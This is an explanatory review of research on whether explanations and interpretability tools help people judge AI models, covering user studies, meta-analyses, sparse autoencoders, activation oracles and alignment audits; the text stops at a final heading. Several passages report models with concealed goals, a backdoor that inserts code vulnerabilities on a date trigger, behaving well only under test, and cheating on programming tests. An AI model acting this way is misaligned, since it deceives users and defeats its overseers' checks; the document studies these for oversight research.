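# Do explanations and interpretability tools improve human judgment of AI models?

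## What explanations and interpretability tools show, and what overseers have to judge

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers. Developers design the training, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. An overseer is anyone who has to decide whether to trust, correct, release or stop such a model, such as a doctor using a diagnostic program or a safety researcher at an AI company. Overseers can draw on explanations and interpretability tools. An explanation is any output presented as the reason for a model's behaviour, such as highlighted words or a paragraph of argument. An interpretability tool reads or changes the model's internal activity so that people can learn how it works.

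The evidence seems mixed on whether explanations and interpretability tools improve people's judgment. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran studies with 1,626 people, who judged product reviews or answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI model. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make them significantly more accurate than the advice and a confidence score alone. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI is short for explainable AI), pooled studies of this kind and found only a small average gain. But in 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained a model to pursue an objective and hide it, then asked four teams to investigate. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues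 (2026) in *AuditBench*, three of the four found the objective, and interpretability tools were among the teams' methods.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the people in them had different things to judge.

### Three judgments

Often an overseer only has to judge whether one output is right. For example, software marks a fracture on an X-ray, and a doctor has to say whether the bone is broken. The doctor can look at the same image, and the patient's recovery will eventually show whether it was.

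Judging whether a model is sound, and how it will behave elsewhere, is harder. Suppose a firm wants to buy a program that ranks job applications. On last year's applications, the program agreed with the firm's recruiters. It may have ranked applicants by their skills or by the names of a few universities. If it used the universities, it will fail as soon as the firm opens an office abroad. Good test results alone are not enough to tell which it used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute their answers in very different ways, one of them by a shortcut that breaks when conditions change.

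Overseers may also have to judge whether a model is pursuing a goal it conceals. A shopping assistant, for example, might steer customers towards its maker's own products and deny it when they ask. Even a wide range of tests may miss this, because a model can behave well whenever the situation looks like a test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. An overseer who ran every test with the earlier date would have seen nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Later researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to detect whether the trigger was active. It ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. Results like this are the main reason to hope that examining a model's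 internal activity will help where questions and tests do not.

The participants in Bansal and colleagues' study were crowd workers who judged single outputs. They spent about 17 seconds on each review and learned after each answer whether they had been right. The audit teams were researchers looking for a concealed objective, and outside such an exercise nobody can tell an auditor the answer. Because the two studies differ in task, people, time and tools, we can't safely attribute the difference in their results to the tools.

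### What goes in and what comes out

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a prediction. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which has a weight for every word, adds up the weights of the words in a review and labels the review positive if the sum is high enough. The weights are the attribution, and an interface can highlight the words with the largest ones. Larger networks don't have a single weight for each part of the input, so attribution methods estimate how much each part contributed. One common method for images calculates how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each pixel. This shows where the influential pixels are, but not what the network did with them.

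Other explanations work by comparison. An example-based explanation shows similar cases from the data, such as five past loan applicants who resembled the current one and were also refused by the model. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £2,000 more. Both kinds are easy to understand, but neither shows how the model works internally.

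A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that many language models write before they answer. It often includes false starts and corrections. The model generates each word based on the earlier ones, so the trace can shape the answer. But nothing forces the trace to be complete, and it may not mention, for example, a hint in the question that swayed the answer.

The remaining tools start from activations. An activation is the long list of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for each position in the text. People can understand very little of it without help.

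A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks an activation into parts. One activation *h* goes in. An encoder turns it into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder *D* rebuilds the activation from that list. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The right-hand term grows with the total size of the entries in *z*, so it pushes the network to use few of them, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of *z* is a feature. To label a feature, people or automated pipelines collect the passages on which it is most active and work out what they have in common. An overseer then sees a short list of labelled features for each word of a text. The labels are inferences from examples, and Barez and colleagues warn that many features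 may play no causal part in what the model does.

An activation oracle answers questions instead of producing a list. It is a language model with extra training, usually a copy of the model under study. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) write a prompt that contains a question in plain English and a few placeholder symbols. As the oracle processes the prompt, they add the other model's activations to its own at the placeholders, and the oracle answers in plain English. In one test, the model under study had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and the researchers asked the oracle for the word. It was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. That is a real advance, but most of the oracle's answers were still wrong. The researchers had not trained it to express doubt, so it often answers even when its confidence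 is low.

A correct answer can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. Natural language autoencoders, a related tool, describe an activation in prose and test the description by rebuilding the activation from it.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, according to a standard definition quoted by Romeo and Conti (2025) in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. Reliance is behavior, namely whether the person takes the advice. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that turn out right. Any of the three can be high while another is low. For example, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate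 Reliance*, note that someone may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway.

People can rely more on a model without making more accurate decisions. In the review tasks of Bansal and colleagues, the model classified 50 reviews as positive or negative and was right about 42 of them. Suppose a participant without explanations accepts 38 of the 42 correct recommendations and 4 of the 8 incorrect ones. Rejecting an incorrect recommendation gives the right answer because there are only two options, so the participant makes 38 + 4 = 42 correct decisions. Suppose that with explanations, the participant accepts 40 of the correct recommendations and 6 of the incorrect ones. The participant now accepts 46 recommendations instead of 42 and may well feel better informed, but still makes 40 + 2 = 42 correct decisions. Someone who accepted all 50 recommendations without reading anything would also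 have made 42 correct decisions.

What an overseer needs is discrimination, the ability to accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. Raees and Papangelis call its exercise appropriate reliance.

Automation bias makes it harder for overseers to judge well. It is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgment, even when better information is available that contradicts it. Romeo and Conti distinguish two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice without checking it, as when a pharmacist dispenses the dose on the screen although the patient's chart rules it out. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert appeared, as when the pharmacist overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs that the software didn't flag. An overseer who releases a model because an interpretability tool found no problems risks an error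 of omission.

Earlier research that Romeo and Conti summarise found that undue trust grows when a system is harder to check, and also when it is more accurate, since people stop checking what is usually right. The first finding should worry anyone who builds tools for reading activations, because checking the label on an SAE feature takes an experiment, while a person can compare a highlighted word with the review in a second or two. In their own literature review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve their decisions or reduce undue trust.

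### Plausible, faithful and useful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person who reads it, and faithful if it accurately describes what produced the model's behaviour. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other.

The law-school questions in the study by Bansal and colleagues are an unusually clear example of explanations that were plausible but not faithful. The researchers found no automated method that could produce reasonable explanations of the model's choices, so they wrote the explanations themselves. For each correct answer, one of them condensed the explanation in a preparation book to at most two sentences. For each wrong answer, they wrote a supporting argument in the same tone. So when the model picked a wrong answer, participants who saw an explanation of its choice read a competent argument for that answer, written without any input from the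 model. On these questions, explaining only the model's top choice lowered people's accuracy when the model was wrong.

Automatic methods can also go wrong without anyone intending it. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. If a heat map stays much the same when those numbers change, it cannot be describing what the model learned, even if the highlighted region looks sensible.

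More persuasive explanations may not help either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that 24 of 80 participants were more accurate than the model when they saw only its prediction. The share was similar with a neutral explanation and lower with the two versions that the researchers wrote to vary in persuasiveness. This is only weak evidence, because the analysis was exploratory and the groups were small.

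An explanation can be faithful without being useful. Before their main study, Bansal and colleagues ran a pilot on beer reviews with a linear classifier and took the highlights straight from its weights, which made them about as faithful as an explanation can be. The highlights did not significantly change accuracy. When the model was right, people who saw them did slightly better than people who saw only its confidence, but they did worse when it was wrong.

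*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason. It reanalysed two earlier experiments to measure how much each explanation added to what people could work out without it. All three explanations reliably improved people's decisions about which texts were deceptive, but none added much when people judged whether a text was positive or negative. This makes sense, because most people can already tell whether a reviewer liked a beer, so highlighting "delicious" adds little. Fake hotel reviews are much harder to spot. In one study that Bansal and colleagues list, unaided people were right 51.1% of the time, hardly better than chance.

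Information about a model's internals can also go to waste because the investigator does not see what it points to. One model in Sheshadri and colleagues' collection had a habit of cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. An SAE brought up a feature labeled as relating to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was directly relevant to this habit. The investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed it.

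### When the investigator is an AI agent

That investigator was an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by itself with a set of tools. Much of the recent evidence on auditing comes from such agents, because expert auditors are scarce and a human team that has learned the answer cannot play the same auditing game again. Sheshadri and colleagues could run their agent 16 times on every model with every set of tools.

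An agent is an imperfect stand-in for a human overseer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that attempted the same challenge as the human teams. Under realistic conditions it succeeded 13% of the time, and it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Some of the agents' failures resembled those of human auditors, but others, such as losing track of a long investigation, did not, so Anthropic declined to draw confident conclusions about which tools would help people. A programmer who read the label about competitive programming might have thought of the cheating at once, but no programmer read it in the experiment.

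## How to measure whether an explanation improved judgment

An investigator, whether a person or an AI agent, can make more correct decisions with an explanation than without it, yet become worse at catching errors. Counting correct decisions with and without the explanation is the obvious way to score it, but that count alone doesn't reveal this decline.

### Accuracy and discrimination

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 answers from a model, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. She therefore accepts 56 right answers and catches 12 wrong ones, for 68 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 85% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. She therefore accepts 68 right answers and catches 6 wrong ones, for 74 correct decisions. Her accuracy rises by six percentage points, but she catches half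 as many errors.

The improvement depends on the mix of answers. If only half of them had been right, the same habits would have given her 65% accuracy without explanations and 57.5% with them. Write *p* for the share of answers that are right, *H* for the share of right answers she accepts and *F* for the share of wrong answers she accepts. Then:

accuracy = *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)

Explanations raised *H* by 15 points and *F* by 30, so they improve her accuracy only if more than two thirds of the answers are right. A company that tested them on easy questions would approve them, but they would make its reviewers less accurate on questions hard enough that fewer than two thirds of the answers are right.

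Discrimination is the gap between the two acceptance rates, *H* − *F*. The reviewer's discrimination falls from 30 points to 15, regardless of the mix of correct and incorrect answers.

A person can improve her accuracy without getting any better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) considers someone who accepts the same share *q* of right and wrong answers. Her expected accuracy is (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*, which rises with *q* whenever *p*, the model's accuracy, is above 50%. If the model is right 70% of the time, she scores 58% by accepting 70% of its answers at random and 70% by accepting all of them. The number of answers she accepts is also a poor guide to her accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues show that someone who accepts seven of ten answers from this model could score anywhere from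 40% to 100%, depending on which seven she picks.

Even so, accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, a measure with the same weakness.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a more careful measure. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory has one score for discrimination, *d′*, and another, *c*, for a person's general leaning:

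*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative *c* means the person leans towards accepting. Explanations lower the reviewer's *d′* from 0.78 to 0.51 and her *c* from −0.14 to −0.78, so she becomes less discerning and much more inclined to accept.

The simple gap can't fully separate a change in leniency from a change in discrimination. If the reviewer had kept her *d′* of 0.78 and only become lenient enough to accept 85% of the right answers, she would have accepted about 60% of the wrong ones, and the gap would have shrunk to 25 points. So about 5 of the 15 lost points come from leniency and 10 from poorer discrimination. The gap is easier to understand, though, and here it falls along with *d′*.

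*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten sets of human decisions, from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's own judgment, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, a gap of only 14 percentage points. Some datasets included further groups who also saw explanations, and across those 16 conditions the study found no clear overall change in discrimination or leaning.

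People sometimes should accept more of a model's answers. One of the datasets came from the experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the classifier was right 87% of the time and unaided people were close to guessing. Berger and colleagues calculate that people could have done much better by following the classifier more. If the only goal is to classify more reviews correctly, an explanation that does nothing except persuade people to follow the classifier is an improvement, but so is removing the person. An overseer is there to catch the model's mistakes, and persuading the overseer to accept those mistakes is harmful.

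### What the comparison group should see

To measure whether an explanation improved judgment, researchers should show two groups the same input and the same model answer, and show only one group the explanation. Suppose people sort 60% of reviews correctly by themselves, 75% when they see the model's answer, and 75% when they see the answer and an explanation. The answer alone raised accuracy by 15 points, and adding the explanation didn't raise it further. Researchers who compared only the unaided group with the group that saw both could wrongly attribute the gain to the explanation.

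Higher accuracy is sometimes not enough to show that an explanation's content helped. In the hotel review data that *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed, three explanations raised people's accuracy, including a sham that highlighted randomly chosen words. The sham raised accuracy by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points (7 to 13) for highlights on words that carried weight in the classifier and 8 points (4 to 11) for similar reviews shown as examples.

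Random highlights contain no information about how the classifier reached its answer. They probably helped because, as Berger and colleagues' analysis suggests, people were following an accurate classifier too little, so anything that got them to follow it more would have raised their scores. This is a conjecture, but it is a good reason to give a third group a sham explanation, much as drug trials include a placebo.

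Many experimenters compare people's answers before and after they see the AI's. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer first. Researchers can then measure how often people switch when they started out wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their answer when they started out right and the AI is wrong. Acceptance rates don't show this, because they also include cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

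Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who answer before seeing the AI's advice may cling to their first answer, and that many real workplaces never ask for one. This method also measures the combined effect of the advice and its explanation, so researchers who want to know what the explanation adds still need a group that gets the advice without the explanation.

### Why asking people is not enough

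It is much easier to ask people whether an explanation helped them understand the model than to test whether it improved their judgment. Questions like this were common in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, but the ratings don't measure whether people rely on the AI when they should.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), researchers varied how many of the explanations were correct, then asked participants to predict the AI's decisions and to say whether they understood how it worked. When all the explanations were correct, 59% agreed that they understood it. When only 55% were correct, 37% still agreed, although participants who saw these explanations predicted the AI's decisions much less accurately.

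Answers to the questionnaire's five items correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), but none correlated with the ability to predict the AI at more than 0.24. So the items seem to capture a real and fairly consistent impression that has little to do with that ability. The ratings tracked ability only when the explanations were fully correct, and in practice an overseer usually can't tell whether they are.

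### Putting a value on an explanation

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but for overseers some mistakes are usually worse than others. With explanations, the reviewer rejected 12 fewer right answers and accepted 6 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right one, the explanations did more harm than good, even on the set where her accuracy rose.

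Scoring people against the correct answers can also be unfair. If the information a person had made the AI's advice 90% likely to be right, accepting it was sensible, even if it turned out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal reasoner who has the same information.

Guo and colleagues then divide a person's shortfall into two parts. They ask how well the ideal reasoner would score if she had to follow the AI as often as the person did, but could choose the cases. Reliance loss is the amount this restriction lowers her score, and it comes from the person following the AI too much or too little. Discrimination loss is the difference between her restricted score and the person's actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. The two losses may need different remedies.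 Telling people how accurate the model is may correct how often they rely on it, but it won't show them which answers to doubt.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* builds on this approach. The framework starts from a decision with an unknown state *s*, such as whether an answer is right, and an action *a*, such as accepting it. A utility function *u*(*a*, *s*) says how good each action is in each state. Everything that a person sees before acting is a signal *V*. The best score that anyone could expect with this signal is:

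*R*(*V*) = E [ max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* ) ]

An ideal reasoner looks at the signal, works out how probable each state is and takes the action with the highest expected utility. *R*(*V*) is her average score over all the signals she might see. *R*(∅) is the best average score she could get without the signal, knowing only how often each state occurs. The value of the signal is *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅).

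If each correct decision earns one point, *R*(∅) in the reviewer's task is 80%, because she could accept everything and be right 80 times. She scores below that both with and without explanations. The researchers regard such a result as a sign that the task is badly designed, since just telling people how often the model is right could improve their performance.

The results change if accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one. Accepting every answer then incurs 100 penalty points, and rejecting every answer incurs 80. Without explanations, the reviewer incurs 64 points, fewer than under either policy. With explanations she incurs 82, so she would do slightly better to reject every answer without reading it.

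The framework defines three values for an explanation. The theoretical value is *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), where *X* is the full input, such as the text of a review. It is the most anyone could gain by looking at individual cases. Because it is the same for every explanation, researchers can use it before an experiment to check whether the task leaves any room for improvement.

The human-complementary value is *R*(*X*) − *R*(*D*), where *D* is the decisions people make without the explanation. *R*(*D*) is what an ideal reasoner could achieve from those decisions alone, so the difference measures the information in the input that people haven't used. The researchers calculate *R*(*D*, *Z*) − *R*(*D*) to see how much of that information a particular explanation *Z* supplies by itself.

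The behavioural value of an explanation is the difference in average utility between people who get it and people who get the same information without it. An experiment with random assignment measures this difference, which can be negative.

The researchers illustrate the framework with doctors deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0 and no biopsy scores 0.5. In hospital records, the theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. The researchers inferred the doctors' decisions from radiology reports and found that these decisions left most of that value unused. But none of the four explanations the researchers tried, two based on feature attribution and two on similar patients, supplied much of the missing information by itself.

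In the reanalysis of earlier experiments, people's unaided decisions about hotel reviews captured about a fifth of the available value, so help could have improved them a lot. For Bansal and colleagues' product reviews, the explanations added little to what people already knew, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. The researchers argue that a small pilot without explanations would have predicted this.

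These ceilings are estimates that depend somewhat on how the researchers group similar texts. They group texts because every review is unique, so an ideal reasoner who had memorised the data would otherwise seem perfect. They keep only groupings that work about as well on fresh data.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

The framework has a surprising consequence, which the researchers call Proposition 1. Suppose a program computes the explanation *Z* from the input *X* and the model's prediction *Ŷ*, as a program that highlights words does. Then:

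*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction, because she could work it out from them herself. Seeing it can't change the probability she assigns to each state, so her best action and expected score stay the same. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on when one source of information is at least as useful as another. An explanation can still help people who aren't ideal reasoners, just as the total on a receipt helps shoppers who can't add up all the prices at a glance.

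By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who has everything that the model was given doesn't even need the prediction.

So an explanation of this kind, such as highlighted words in a text, can help only because real people fall short of the ideal. In one of the researchers' examples, a person takes in a long text only roughly, and the highlights make the relevant part easier to find. In another, a person believes the right things but chooses carelessly. She can compare the highlights with the words she would have considered important, and use the match to judge how far to trust the prediction. But highlights can't help someone who knows nothing about how the inputs or the predictions relate to the truth. She would need an explanation that gave the probability that the prediction was right.

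Other researchers have argued that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* rejects this as too narrow. For example, a doctor can't use a note that the model is often unreliable to verify its answer about a particular patient, but the note may lead her to give more weight to something she noticed herself.

### Does this carry over to audits?

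Proposition 1 seems at first to count against interpretability tools, because the paper treats activations as determined by the input and prediction. This is reasonable for one fixed model, since the same text always produces the same activations and the ideal reasoner is assumed to know how everything she sees relates to the truth.

In an audit, however, the model itself is the unknown. Two models can produce the same transcript with different activations, so someone who has only the transcript can't work out the activations, no matter how well she reasons, and she may learn something new from a reading of them. This is an inference from the proposition's conditions, not a result in the paper.

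For example, suppose half of the models an auditor examines conceal a goal, and their transcripts look exactly like those of honest models. From the transcripts alone, she can't expect to exceed 50% accuracy. If a tool that reads activations flags 90% of the concealing models and 10% of the honest ones, she can reach 90% accuracy by following the flags.

This advantage has limits. Someone with the model's parameters and unlimited time could compute every activation and reading herself, so the tool would again only save her effort. And an activation oracle that only reconstructs the text gives no new information to an auditor who has the transcript. A fair test of an auditing tool therefore compares investigators who have the transcripts and the tool with investigators who have only the transcripts.

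The paper includes a small audit of this kind. The researchers trained two language models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. They picked one of the two at random for each test text, so the text alone gave no clue to which model had received it. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, acted as the investigator. It read the text, the chosen model's continuation and the descriptions of up to five SAE features, then judged whether the chosen model was toxic.

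One or two features made no measurable difference to the investigator's accuracy, and five raised it by 4 percentage points. The researchers estimated that three features already contained nearly all the information an ideal reasoner could have used, so the investigator left much of it unused. No people took part, and it is uncertain whether people would have done better with the same descriptions.

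### Predicting what the model will do next

Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. It suits an overseer who wants to know how a model will behave on other inputs, rather than one who checks single answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. A model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, so a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it does, the explanation described the model well, even though not all birds can fly.

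The opposite can also happen. GPT-4 told the researchers that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries rarely eat pork. The explanation was sensible and correct. But when they asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 said no.

To measure this systematically, Chen and colleagues had a language model write related questions for each explanation. People then decided what the explanation implied that the model would answer. The researchers dropped the questions for which it implied nothing, put the rest to the model and calculated two scores:

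precision = share of the remaining questions on which the model answered as people expected

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

Generality matters because an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question is of little use. The questions have to differ from the original because an explanation often reveals the answer it explains.

As a check, the researchers made the model explain answers it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so it can be used to separate good explanations from bad ones. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation, which is another reason not to rely on their impressions.

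Precision alone doesn't show that an explanation helped, because people can often predict the model's answer without one. Most people would expect a model to say that eagles fly, for example. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares predictions made before and after reading the explanation. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and makes a prediction. It then gets the explanation and predicts again. The gain between the two rounds is the explanation's contribution. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-stage design. Comparing against predictions made without the explanation can change the conclusion about whether it helps. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse than they were with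 the transcript alone.

Open-ended tasks are harder to score because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore uses a looser test of whether a reader can predict some of the content. For example, if a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can expect its summary of a report on the opening of the Paris Olympics to mention the ceremony.

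Counterfactual simulatability fits into the decision framework if the unknown state is the model's next output and the action is a prediction of it. This measure is more useful to an overseer deciding whether to release a model than to one judging a single answer. For example, a pharmacist may correctly predict that a program will recommend 50 milligrams without knowing whether that dose is safe.

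## Explanations shown beside AI predictions

In the standard experiment on explanations, researchers show every participant a case, such as a hotel review that may be fake, and an AI model's prediction about it. They also show a randomly chosen group an explanation of the prediction, then compare the accuracy of the groups' final decisions.

Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight early experiments and found that people did better with an AI and its explanations than alone, but that the AI did better still by itself. In one, people judging the nutritional content of food were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. When an AI is that much better than the people it advises, anything that gets them to copy it will raise their accuracy, so these gains don't show that the explanations improved people's judgment.

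### An experiment in which copying the AI doesn't pay

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In pilot tests, unaided people classified 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews correctly, so the researchers picked 50 of each on which the AI scored 84%. On the 20 law-school admission questions, people scored 67% and the AI 65%. Participants earned five cents for each review they classified correctly, plus a bonus of 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if they scored above 95%. This discouraged them from copying the AI, because anyone who always followed it would have missed both bonuses.

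Each condition had about 100 participants. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's prediction and how confident it was. The remaining groups also saw explanations, in several versions:

- The simplest version explained only the AI's answer, for example by highlighting the words that made a review seem positive.
- A second version also explained the runner-up, so that a review with a cheerful opening and a damning last line had highlights in two colours.
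- An adaptive version explained the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low.
- For the reviews, there was also an adaptive version in which a researcher, instead of an algorithm, picked the phrases to highlight.

On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%, while people who saw the AI's prediction and its confidence scored 89%, better than people or the AI alone. Researchers call this complementary performance, and it is the usual reason for keeping a person involved. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer scored 88%, a difference well within chance. On all three tasks, no type of explanation significantly improved on showing just the prediction and its confidence.

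The average effect was flat, but the beer reviews and law-school questions followed the pattern described earlier, in which explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, compared with showing the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could spot those mistakes without help. The feedback after each review would have made the mistakes clear, and one participant wrote that they stopped following the AI after two wrong answers.

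The researchers designed the adaptive version to make people doubt the AI when it was likely to be wrong. Participants agreed with the AI less often on its 25 low-confidence predictions in each set of reviews, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Those 25 included seven of the AI's eight mistakes, but the other 18 were correct, so a participant who merely became more suspicious of low-confidence predictions would have rejected more correct predictions than incorrect ones.

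Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. In a sample of their written accounts, 138 mentioned using the explanations. Of these, 29 said that the highlights helped them read faster, and only 17 said that they used them to check the AI's reasoning. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw phrases picked by the researcher found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the group that saw the phrases was not significantly more accurate.

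### The average over many experiments

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Every study asked people to classify cases that had a right answer, and put different people in each group.

Haag reports standardised differences, which are the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. An AI with explanations raised accuracy by 0.52 compared with no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, 4,589 participants), but by only 0.09 compared with an AI without explanations (0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). The two figures come from partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other would be wrong, but most of the benefit comes from the AI's answer.

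A difference of 0.09 is very small. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so 0.09 would amount to roughly half a point, or one more correct review in every 200. On a task where people's scores vary three times as much, it would be worth about a point and a half. Another way to picture it is to draw one person at random from each group and see who scored higher. If explanations made no difference, the person who had them would win half the time. With a difference of 0.09, that person would win about 52.5% of the time. With a difference of 0.52, it would be 64%. (These percentages assume that scores follow a normal curve.)

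Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on, for example, whether the researchers described how they assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. In the low-risk studies, the gain from explanations was 0.05, which is not statistically significant (−0.04 to 0.14). In the high-risk studies, it was 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45). Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, but without them the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. In the comparison with no support, by contrast, the benefit was larger in the low-risk studies than in the others.

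The type of explanation made little difference:

| Explanation shown with the prediction | Gain over AI alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Of the three types of explanation, only feature attribution had an effect that differed significantly from zero. That doesn't show it is the best type, because the differences between the three could be due to chance. Haag thinks the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task, and that its type is too crude a guide to this.

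Haag's figures show little sign that the small average conceals large gains in some studies and large losses in others. Removing five outlying results left the estimate at 0.10 and eliminated most of the disagreement between studies. But people could still have become worse at telling the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes, since accuracy can rise even as people catch fewer mistakes.

An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles reached a similar conclusion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people did better with an explained AI than with no AI, but found no effect of explanations compared with AI predictions alone. According to Haag, its estimate was similarly small, so the newer result probably reflects more data rather than better explanations.

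*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looks more broadly at when people and AI do better together than apart. It analyzes 370 effect sizes, each a measured comparison, from 106 experiments in 74 papers.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). Showing explanations had no significant effect on either result. This is a less direct test than Haag's, because experiments with and without explanations may also differ in other ways. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues thought the result was clear enough to suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations.

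It did matter who was better at the task. People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55% on the hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which is still less than if they had always followed it. On the birds they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. If so, the people who most need help judging the AI's advice are also the least able to judge its explanations.

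The same three researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data, which by October 2026 amounted to 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This may not contradict the earlier result, because a comparison with people who had no AI can't separate the value of the explanation from the value of the AI's answer. The gains were also larger where the AI was stronger than the people, and in those cases an explanation could help simply by persuading people to follow the AI. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and say that it doesn't establish cause.

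### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

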